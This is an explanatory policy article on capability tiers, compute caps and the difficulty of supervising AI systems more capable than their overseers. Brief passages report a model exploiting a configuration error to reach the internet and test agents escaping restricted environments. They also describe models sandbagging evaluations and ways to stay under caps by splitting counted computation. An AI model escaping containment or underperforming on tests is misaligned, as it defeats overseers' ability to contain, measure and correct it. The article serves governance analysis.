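# Capability tiers and compute limits for AI, and the containment of systems more capable than their overseers

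## What the limits restrict and why a capability gap matters

Capability tiers and compute limits are two proposed ways of regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Under capability tiers, a regulator sorts AI systems into classes by what they can do and sets rules for each class. A system that outperforms experts in most fields would face many more duties than a translation program. A compute limit restricts how much computation ("compute") a developer may use to build or run a system. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, combines both in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He proposes hard caps on computation and tiers based on a system's autonomy (acting in many steps without supervision), generality (its range of tasks) and intelligence (expert-level skill).

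Supporters of such limits mainly argue that people may be unable to oversee, contain or switch off a system far more capable than they are.

### Training, inference and computation

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers ("weights") that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program scores the network's output on an example, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question.

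Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In early 2025, Aguirre estimated that training models like GPT, Claude and Gemini took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a rate that relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need more than 600 years to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would finish in a little over three weeks. This is why developers train the largest models in big data centres, and why regulators think they could count computation.

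A compute cap is an amount or rate of computation that nobody may exceed. Capping the total FLOP used in training is meant to restrict how capable a model becomes, while capping the FLOP/s at inference restricts how fast it runs. Aguirre wants both caps. Many rules are milder and set only a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a duty applies, such as reporting or safety testing.

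More training compute has usually produced more capable models because it allows a larger network and more examples to train it on. For a given network design, the gains on well-defined scores are regular enough that researchers describe them with "scaling laws". Aguirre relies on these laws but concedes that the relationship is looser for broad abilities. He thinks a larger training run will almost certainly bring new abilities, though it is hard to predict which. The historical record also somewhat overstates the effect of compute, since developers were improving their data and algorithms over the same years, and such improvements can substitute for some of the compute.

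A cap on training compute alone would leave open another route to higher capability, which is to use more computation at inference. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, Aguirre reports 56% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, against 78% and 88% for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Human experts average 70%. Developers also train such models to reason at length, so the extra inference does not account for all of the improvement. Aguirre estimates that o3 probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that a competent person solves in a minute or two at most. At the upper figure, two thousand puzzles would use as much computation as training GPT-4 did.

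### Supervision, and what a gap does to it

An overseer is the person, institution or trusted AI system responsible for supervising an AI system, much as an instructor supervises a learner driver. Oversight means judging whether a system's work and conduct are acceptable and correcting them, as when the instructor decides that the learner took a junction too fast and has them do it again. Monitoring is narrower. It means observing what a system does, or its recorded reasoning, to notice trouble, as the instructor does by watching the road, the mirrors and the speedometer.

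Early driving lessons may take place on a fenced practice ground. The fence is like containment, because it limits where the car can go however the learner steers. The instructor's brake pedal is like an emergency shutdown, which for AI must stop a system and all its copies quickly enough to prevent serious harm.

Writers distinguish control from oversight in different ways. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and use "oversight" mostly for detecting and correcting failures. More importantly, they argue that oversight requires understanding. An overseer generally needs to know a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact and how it responds to different kinds of change. They give the speedometer as an example of an instrument that helps, but someone still has to know what its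 reading means.

A capability gap is how far an AI system exceeds its overseer at the tasks that matter for supervision. If a rally driver took a lesson from someone who had never driven, the instructor could still read the speedometer and press the brake, but couldn't tell whether a slide through a bend was a mistake or good technique. In the same way, a capability gap weakens an overseer's judgement more than it weakens containment or the ability to stop the system, though containment can also fail if the system knows of a flaw in it that the overseer doesn't.

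A system can be better than people at a particular task without creating this problem. As Aguirre notes, a top chess program makes moves that no person could predict, but it generally does nothing but play chess. Its supervisors can therefore oversee it without being as good at chess.

The power differential includes the capability gap as well as advantages in speed, number of copies and access to resources. Aguirre lists several such advantages: AI systems do not tire, they run faster on more hardware, people can copy them along with everything they have learned, and they can communicate at machine speed. He estimates that running the original GPT-4 at about the pace of human thought took 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. On paper, then, the ten thousand chips that could train such a model in three weeks could afterwards run about 3,000 copies of it at once.

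A single overseer will read almost none of the answers that 3,000 copies of a system produce, though each answer is no harder to assess than if there were only one copy. A mediocre system with an administrator's passwords may do more harm than a brilliant one without them. The distinction between power and capability matters for policy because slowing a system down or taking away its passwords reduces the power differential but leaves the capability gap unchanged.

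### Five requirements for meaningful human control

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (November 2025) defines meaningful human control by five requirements: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown.

- Comprehensibility concerns whether people can follow the system. An earlier research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), defines comprehension as the human ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. The second half is the harder one, since it asks for a forecast.
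- Goal modification means that people can change what the system is working towards once it is running. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat this as part of being in control at all: whoever is in charge must be able to reset goals continually, not only choose them at the start.
- Behavioural boundaries are limits that hold whatever the goal. Manheim and Homewood point out that such limits depend on someone defining in advance what is allowed, or judging it on the spot. That is routine for a narrow machine and very hard for a system with an open-ended job.
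- Decision override lets a person block or reverse one particular decision while the system carries on with the rest of its work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes the practical difficulty of this when systems act at superhuman speed and scale, especially when many of them interact.
- Emergency shutdown is the last resort. *ARCHES* treats "unplugging" as a special case because it overrides every other instruction.

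This standard is demanding, because a company with a working off switch would still fall short of it if nobody there could follow what its system was doing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a less demanding test for cases where safety depends on people stepping in. They must know enough to see that something is wrong, have time to act, and have some practical way to halt or restrict what the system is doing. Under this test, nobody has to approve every action by hand, and tested procedures and automated monitoring can do much of the work. The test is still easy to fail. An organisation may have the authority and the means to shut a system down but not dare to do so, because it has no acceptable way of running essential services without it.

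Both standards concern control, which Aguirre distinguishes from alignment, the question of whether an AI system does what people want. A chauffeur who always drives well but ignores the passenger's directions might be aligned with the passenger's interests, although the passenger does not control the car.

### The argument for limits

The case for compute limits rests on three claims: more computation produces more capable systems, supervision fails when a system is sufficiently more capable than its overseers, and governments should therefore limit computation until overseers can supervise such systems.

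The idea of deliberately handicapping an AI system predates current proposals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists the methods that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had collected for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human experts. One method is "stunting", or running the AI on inferior hardware, which is listed in the same group as "boxing", or containment. A legal cap on compute is a form of stunting applied to a whole industry.

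Each claim in the chain can fail while the others hold. Aguirre himself calls computation a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk. If better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, a fixed cap will allow increasingly capable systems. The supervision problem would remain just as serious, but the cap would be the wrong way to address it.

*Control Inversion* argues that a large capability gap defeats supervision, citing conflict with a superior opponent, mismatched speed and complexity, and competitive pressure. It advocates no policy; the proposal for caps comes from the earlier essay. Clark (2025), an Anthropic employee writing in the newsletter *Import AI 435*, judged such arguments harder to rebut than before, because problems that safety researchers had long predicted now appear in deployed systems. The point about the researchers' track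 record is fair, but those systems are well short of superintelligence, so their misbehaviour is only indirect evidence about the effects of a much larger gap.

The claim may not hold as a general rule. Fuel-injector pumps operate too quickly for any human to oversee, as Manheim and Homewood observe, but engineers routinely control them by defining the limits beforehand. Speed alone therefore does not prevent control, but it becomes a problem when nobody can say in advance everything a system might do. Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose varying degrees of control through AI behaviour far below the level of superintelligence. If they are right, keeping the capability gap small would not be enough to keep people in control.

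Someone could accept both claims and still reject a limit because it would be unenforceable, too costly, or would hold back only those who obeyed it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he nonetheless wants to slow development by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He therefore accepts much of the worry about supervision but ties the restriction to what a model can do. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).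 Any limit that lasts "until supervision can cope" also needs a way to determine when supervision is adequate.

By late 2026 developers were facing these questions in their own laboratories, with AI agents that carry out long tasks autonomously. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then set teams of agents to attack its defences, and that some escaped their restricted environments before OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic moved early training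 of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, though Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The companies paused voluntarily, and none of the reported reasons was the amount of compute used.

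## How systems are sorted into capability tiers

If a law required such pauses instead of leaving them to the companies, it would have to define which systems it covered. Aguirre does this by counting how many of three properties a system has in a strong form: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Each additional property moves the system up a tier and adds duties for its developer.

### Aguirre's five risk tiers

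The appendixes to the March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* set out five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. In the higher tiers, approval depends on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

| Tier | Trigger | Requirements for training | Requirements for deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
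| RT-1 | Strong in one property | None | Depends on risk and use; national authorities may have to approve a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two properties | Developer registers with its national authority | Safety case keeping the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits; national authorities approve these wherever people can use the model |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three properties | National authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level; the system must also meet specifications for cybersecurity, controllability, an off switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
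| RT-4 | Any model that also exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s at inference | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The largest step is from RT-2, where a developer only has to tell the authority about a training run, to RT-3, where the developer has to wait for permission. RT-4 adds a size test. *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, applies the compute caps to every AI system, so a large enough model would be illegal even if it only predicted the weather.

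### How the test sorts real systems

Aguirre gives a short test for each property, with systems that pass and systems that fail.

| Property | A system is strong if it | Examples | Non-examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | performs many-step tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so | Autonomous vehicles and robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
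| Generality | has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, autonomous vehicles, image generators |
| Intelligence | matches human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general model, across a broad range of tasks) | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is expert at its one task but neither general nor autonomous, so it has one strong property and belongs in RT-1. GPT-4 also belongs there, because it is general but, in Aguirre's view, neither expert nor autonomous. MuZero, another DeepMind program, learned to play Go, chess and many video games without being given the rules. Aguirre counts it as both general and intelligent. It chooses its own moves, but moves in a game are not actions that matter in the real world, so it does not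 count as autonomous. With two strong properties, it falls into RT-2.

Somewhat oddly, developers would have to register a game-playing program with a national authority before training it, but not GPT-4. The intelligence test is also easy for a narrow system to pass, since it measures only what the system does best. Aguirre lists autonomous vehicles as strong in autonomy and weak in generality. If a self-driving car drove as well as a professional, it would also be strong in intelligence, and that improvement alone would move it from RT-1 to RT-2.

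GPT-4's tier depends on how one reads "easily" in the autonomy test. Aguirre notes that developers can turn language models into agents with wrappers, programs that feed a model's output back to it and carry out the actions it proposes. Anyone could do this with GPT-4, but the resulting agent was unreliable. By Aguirre's arithmetic, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about half the time. At 90% per step, the figure falls to 12%. A wrapped GPT-4 could attempt long tasks but would usually fail, which is probably the best defence of calling it weak in autonomy.

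That defence no longer works for the long-running agents of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra is a general model like GPT-4, Aguirre's own example of strong generality. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, which puts it above o3, one of Aguirre's examples of strong intelligence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model found unknown security flaws, and ways to exploit them, "without a person guiding each step", which is very close to the wording of Aguirre's test for autonomy. Astra is therefore strong in all three properties and belongs at least in RT-3.

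OpenAI could contest this classification on the grounds that it monitors what Astra does, so the system does not act without oversight. But the test concerns what a system is able to do, and monitoring does not make it less able. OpenAI could also argue that Astra's abilities are not broad enough. Aguirre labels RT-3 "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, and elsewhere defines full AGI as matching top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, which nobody has shown Astra does. However, his use of o3 as an example implies a much lower bar for strong intelligence, and the classification holds by that standard.

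Under RT-3, a national authority would have had to approve OpenAI's plan before training began, but the tier depends on abilities that the developer cannot measure until the model exists. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that evaluations "over the past few days" had shown how strong Astra was at cyberattack, and by then the model already existed. A regulator would have to work from forecasts or assume the higher tier in advance. OpenAI has done something similar. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes planning as though each new model could reach the company's "High" level in cybersecurity. Assuming the worst is workable for a few large developers, but it will subject some models to requirements that turn out to be unnecessary.

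The deployment requirements of RT-3 would have been even harder to meet. They include alignment with human values, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase. A company in that position could hardly guarantee alignment to a regulator. Unless regulators accepted something weaker than a guarantee, RT-3 would effectively ban the leading agents of 2026.

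### Liability below and above the line

Licensing of this kind takes years to set up, so Aguirre wants legislatures to act first on liability, which determines who pays when a system does harm. An injured person usually has to show that someone was at fault. For systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, he proposes strict liability, under which the developer is responsible even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply this rule to explosives and, as he notes, wild animals.

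Liability would also be "joint and several": everyone responsible for the system would be liable for the harm, and they would settle the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre hopes this risk to their leaders will keep companies from building such systems until they can make them trustworthy.

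A developer can return to ordinary fault-based liability through a "safe harbour". A system can qualify by being weak (roughly, below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow (built for a fixed and limited set of tasks) or passive (with very limited ability to act without direct human involvement). A capable but limited personal assistant could qualify as weak, a self-driving car as narrow, and an expert system that only answers questions as passive. The developer has to make the case to an agency or an accredited auditor. Other safe harbours cover systems that are provably safe and systems that use at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow.

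Liability thus roughly follows the tiers, with strict liability beginning where a system has all three properties. The match is imperfect. A small agent could be strong in all three properties and so belong in RT-3, yet escape strict liability because its developer used little computation. The definitions of weakness also differ, since the tier test is based on the tasks a system does best and the safe harbour on the tasks it is intended for. A developer might market a system that programs at an expert level as a customer-service assistant and claim that it is weak. A court could reject that claim, but it would be better if legislation used one definition for both.

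### Tiers and outright bans

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI for preventing human extinction by AI, would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their environment, and systems whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. It would also limit the general intelligence of AI systems to keep them below superhuman level. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* turns these ideas into national policies, including bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on abilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking. Before running a system, companies would have to show that it will not use forbidden abilities.

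Under Aguirre's tiers, Astra's skill at hacking is a risk that a good enough safety case could cover. ControlAI's policies, however, forbid the ability to hack, so OpenAI could not have run the model without first showing that it would not use that skill.

An advantage of a ban is that companies cannot argue their way into a lower tier or wear down an overworked licensing office. But it is hard to define what a ban should cover. Attackers and the engineers who repair security flaws use the same skill to find them. A strict ban on AI systems improving other AI systems would also cover much ordinary engineering, such as using one model to write code for training the next.

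Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan because it sends all frontier development through one international body. The two plans also differ less than they first appear to, since Aguirre would ban some kinds of development outright, including systems that replicate themselves or can improve themselves autonomously, and RT-4 is itself a prohibition.

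Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a middle course that would slow the feedback loop that worries ControlAI without making it illegal. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation on frontier AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, one of them is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

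### The developers' own thresholds

Developers have been sorting their own models into tiers for several years. They use separate tiers for each type of harm, so a model can reach a high level in one field while staying low in another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

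| Field | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can carry out the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
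| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research; one sign would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A model in the High tier needs security controls while OpenAI develops it. If it is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model in the Critical tier needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard.

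Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, follow a similar division. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, while CB-2 covers models that can help expert teams develop novel weapons, which could do far more damage. A model that reaches CB-1 needs protections against misuse and theft, and one that reaches CB-2 needs stronger protections.

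Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which mark the points where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. The levels cover weapons, cyberattack and AI research, among other fields. DeepMind runs tests intended to alert it before a model reaches a level. After an alert, it plans tighter security and restrictions on deployment.

These thresholds can catch dangers that Aguirre's three properties miss. An AI system that was expert in virology but narrow and passive would be strong only in intelligence, so it would be placed in RT-1 with AlphaFold. Aguirre sees the problem and suggests putting such a system in a higher tier as an exception. OpenAI's framework, however, has no High or Critical threshold for the ability to work autonomously for long periods, which it treats as a subject for research. A general agent that ran a company brilliantly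 but was no help with weapons, hacking or AI research would cross no threshold.

The bigger difference is who decides. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Astra put this arrangement under strain. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and released it broadly on 3 September.

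OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest cyber functions at release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The framework therefore changed what OpenAI built and sold. But OpenAI released a model in its highest tier only 27 days after the first announcement, and throughout that time it wrote the standard, applied it and judged the result. RT-3 would have given the final decision to a national authority.

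Voluntary thresholds also depend on policies that companies can change. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell short, but it dropped that pledge when it revised its policy in February 2026. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents the later delay to the company's next model as an experiment, not a permanent commitment. He now argues that self-regulation is insufficient because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

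### Where the tiers break down

Aguirre's scheme depends on developers being able to build systems that have one or two of the properties without the third. They can do this with narrow systems. AlphaFold, for example, will not become autonomous by getting better at proteins. It is less clear that they can do it with general models, because Aguirre observes that the abilities still missing from AI systems typically rise together.

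One way this happens is through greater reliability on long tasks. Suppose a developer improves a general model's reasoning, without intending to make it more autonomous, and its reliability rises from 90% to 99% per step. Its chance of finishing a 20-step task then rises from 12% to 82%. Since anyone can add a wrapper that lets the model act on its own, the improvement in intelligence also brings autonomy. If most leading models gain all three properties together, they will all end up in RT-3. The tier would then include everything from a passable office agent to a system just short of superintelligence, and only the amount of computation would separate it from RT-4.

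A system's tier can also change after release, because users can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) or connect it to new tools. Aguirre tries to allow for this by counting a system as autonomous if someone can "easily" make it so, and by denying the passive safe harbour to a system that would stop being passive after modest modification. He also wants regulators to assume that users will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model, and he would give no exemption to models whose weights are public.

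These are sensible assumptions, but they require a regulator to judge a model by modifications nobody has yet invented. If someone publishes a much better wrapper a year after a model enters the market in RT-1, the model may then belong in RT-3. The authority could order companies to withdraw it from their services, but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

Capability is also hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task an AI agent can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, records how often the agent succeeds at tasks of each length, and fits a curve to the results. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon looks like a good basis for a legal test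 of autonomy because it is a single number in familiar units.

In June 2026, METR published three horizon readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. If a law required approval for any agent with a horizon above 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt on the lowest reading and covered on the other two.

Estimates of this kind become unstable when an agent nears the ceiling of the test. If it succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and the result depends heavily on a few failures and how evaluators score them. Longer tasks would help, but each one takes skilled people weeks of work, and there may be a stronger model to test by the time they finish.

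A model might also perform below its ability on a test. The Preparedness Framework calls this "sandbagging" and gives evaluators two options: draw out the model's full ability, or use a cautious upper estimate of it. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August took a similarly cautious approach to Astra, tightening controls when the company could not rule out Critical capability. This rule is reasonable while tests can still separate models, but once most new models reach the tests' ceiling, a regulator that followed it would have to place nearly all of them in the top tier.

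Some recent proposals would make the trigger depend partly on how well a system can be supervised. Amodei's plan, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes as a system of checkpoints, would tie capability thresholds to safety but leaves a qualified agency to set the levels. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first shared threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

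OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Unlike an exam, perplexity has no full mark, so it could still distinguish between models that had all passed the exams. However, it is only distantly related to the dangers that the tiers are meant to identify. A model that practises long tasks after its initial training can become far more autonomous without getting any better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which would have to detect this change before models reached the top score on them.

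## How computation is counted and where limits are set

The main advantage of compute limits over capability tiers is that developers can estimate how much computation a training run will need before they start it, whereas they cannot measure a model's abilities until it exists. This only helps if everyone counts computation in the same way. For example, developers often train a new model on an older model's answers, and two engineers could disagree in good faith about whether the new model's total should include the computation that went into the older one.

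### Counting the computation behind an answer

Aguirre's accounting method counts the computation behind a single output, such as a chatbot's answer. The developer lists every computation that could have changed the answer if its result had been different. Aguirre calls this list the output's "compute causal graph". It includes the computation that produced the answer, the training that set the model's weights, and the preparation of the training data and the input. If another AI system wrote some of the data, the list also includes the computation behind that system, and likewise for any earlier systems. The developer stops tracing back wherever a person has significantly changed the material. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

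He then defines three quantities:

- Training compute is the total behind a model, including data preparation, the main training and any fine-tuning.
- Output compute is the total behind one output. It adds the computation used to produce that output to the training compute of every neural network involved.
- The inference rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

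Suppose a model has a training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, uses 10¹⁵ FLOP on each answer and gives one answer every two seconds. The output compute of each answer is then very slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model's inference rate is 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

If a model learned only from material made by people, its training compute is the figure developers usually report. The counting method matters more when developers build a model from other models. The totals in this table are invented examples.

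| Case | What counts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model | The original model, the fine-tuning and the preparation of the fine-tuning data | 5 × 10²⁵ for the original and 10²⁴ for the rest give 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Distilled model (a smaller model that learns from a larger one's outputs) | The training of both models | 5 × 10²⁵ for the larger and 10²⁴ for the smaller give 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
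| Discarded models | Nothing, if a person decided which model to keep | Ten candidates at 5 × 10²⁴ each, of which a person keeps one, give 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Without the rule on distillation, a developer could report only the computation used to train the smaller model, even though many of that model's abilities came from the larger one.

The rule on discarded models is weaker. If a program chose among the ten candidates, all ten would seem to count, for a total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because a different score for any of them could have changed which one was kept. The total would be a tenth of that if a person made the choice, though that person might only have approved a program's ranking.

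If someone posts a chatbot's answer on the web unedited and a developer later trains a model on it, all the compute used to train the chatbot counts toward the new model's total. Text from fifty models trained with about as much compute as GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each) would bring even a tiny new model to Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. A workable standard would have to ignore such small contributions.

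Aguirre presents his method as an example and wants a standards organisation, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to write the detailed rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published its own guidelines, but he finds them less precise than his own and says they leave out more of the computation.

### Aguirre's two caps

The caps that define Aguirre's top risk tier, 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP/s in operation, are starting values that governments could adjust. They would apply to companies that create or host models, but not to their users.

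Neither cap is sufficient alone. A company under only a total cap could train a model just below the limit and then run it on every chip it could buy, while a rate cap alone would let it train ever larger models and run them slowly.

In March 2025, 10²⁷ FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model, so the cap would not have outlawed any existing system. Aguirre does not derive the number from an estimate of what superintelligence would require, and he says a larger or smaller one might be justified once researchers better understand how capability grows with computation. He also doubts that a cap would prevent AGI capable of serious disruption unless the cap were quite low. He proposes the caps as a backstop against superintelligence and relies on liability and the risk tiers to deal with AGI.

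Companies would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, one hundredth of each cap, so regulators would hear about a developer well before it neared a limit. Companies could at first submit good-faith quarterly estimates, but would later attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each output. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required similar but less detailed reports starting at 10²⁶ FLOP.

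Aguirre equates the reporting rate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running a model, or about 100 of the newer B200 chips, which together cost around $5 million. As chips improve, a threshold designed for large data centres can begin to cover much smaller sets of machines.

To see how large the caps are, assume a chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and training runs at 40% of this speed on average, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

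- 100,000 chips perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. They reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.
- 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in two draft treaties, in 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

The rate cap of 10²⁰ FLOP a second limits how fast a language model can produce text. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of the model's "active parameters", the weights it uses to produce that token. A model with 10¹² active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, and the cap would allow 10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10⁷ tokens a second. If each user received 50 tokens a second, the model could hold a million conversations at once.

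The rate cap would be more noticeable on a single hard problem. By Aguirre's upper estimate, o3 used 10²² FLOP on each ARC-AGI puzzle. A system running at the cap would need at least 100 seconds to do that much computation, which is about as long as a person takes to solve one of the puzzles.

Aguirre is inconsistent about what the total cap covers. His main proposal applies it to output compute, but his risk tiers and his example of how to introduce the caps apply it to training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the cap covers output compute, the model has 10²⁶ FLOP left for any one answer, which it would use up in under 12 days at the maximum rate. If the cap covers only training, the model can work on a problem for as long as its owner likes. The difference would matter a great deal for agents that spend weeks on one task.

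### What counts as one system

A company whose model is holding a million conversations could be counted as running either one system at 10²⁰ FLOP/s or a million systems at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each. Aguirre's definition points to a million systems, because the computation in one user's conversation cannot change the answer in another's. But his rule of thumb for a model in steady use is to take the speed of the whole cluster of chips, which would mean the company has one system and has reached the cap.

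The choice could decide whether a popular chatbot is legal. The company could add conversations without limit under the definition, but under the rule of thumb it would have to turn customers away or split its service across several clusters. Legislation would also have to specify whether a cluster's speed means the maximum speed of its chips or the speed they reach in use. The 100,000 chips in the example above have a combined top speed of exactly 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but at 40% utilisation they would produce only 2 × 10⁷ tokens a second.

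The definition fits the purpose of the cap better than the rule of thumb, since a million people asking for recipes do not make a system any harder to control. A million agents working together are more worrying, and their computations belong to the same graph and count together when one agent's message affects what another does. A regulator may find it hard to tell whether agents are working together, since they could communicate through shared files or a website. Tracing also stops where a person makes a significant change, so a company could stay below the cap by having employees rewrite the messages that pass between groups of agents. This would evade the rule, but it would slow the agents down and let people see what they were doing.

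Defining a system by its hardware avoids some of these difficulties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, take this approach in a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Their treaty covers any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

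- they are in the same place;
- the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total;
- their owners have networked them to work together.

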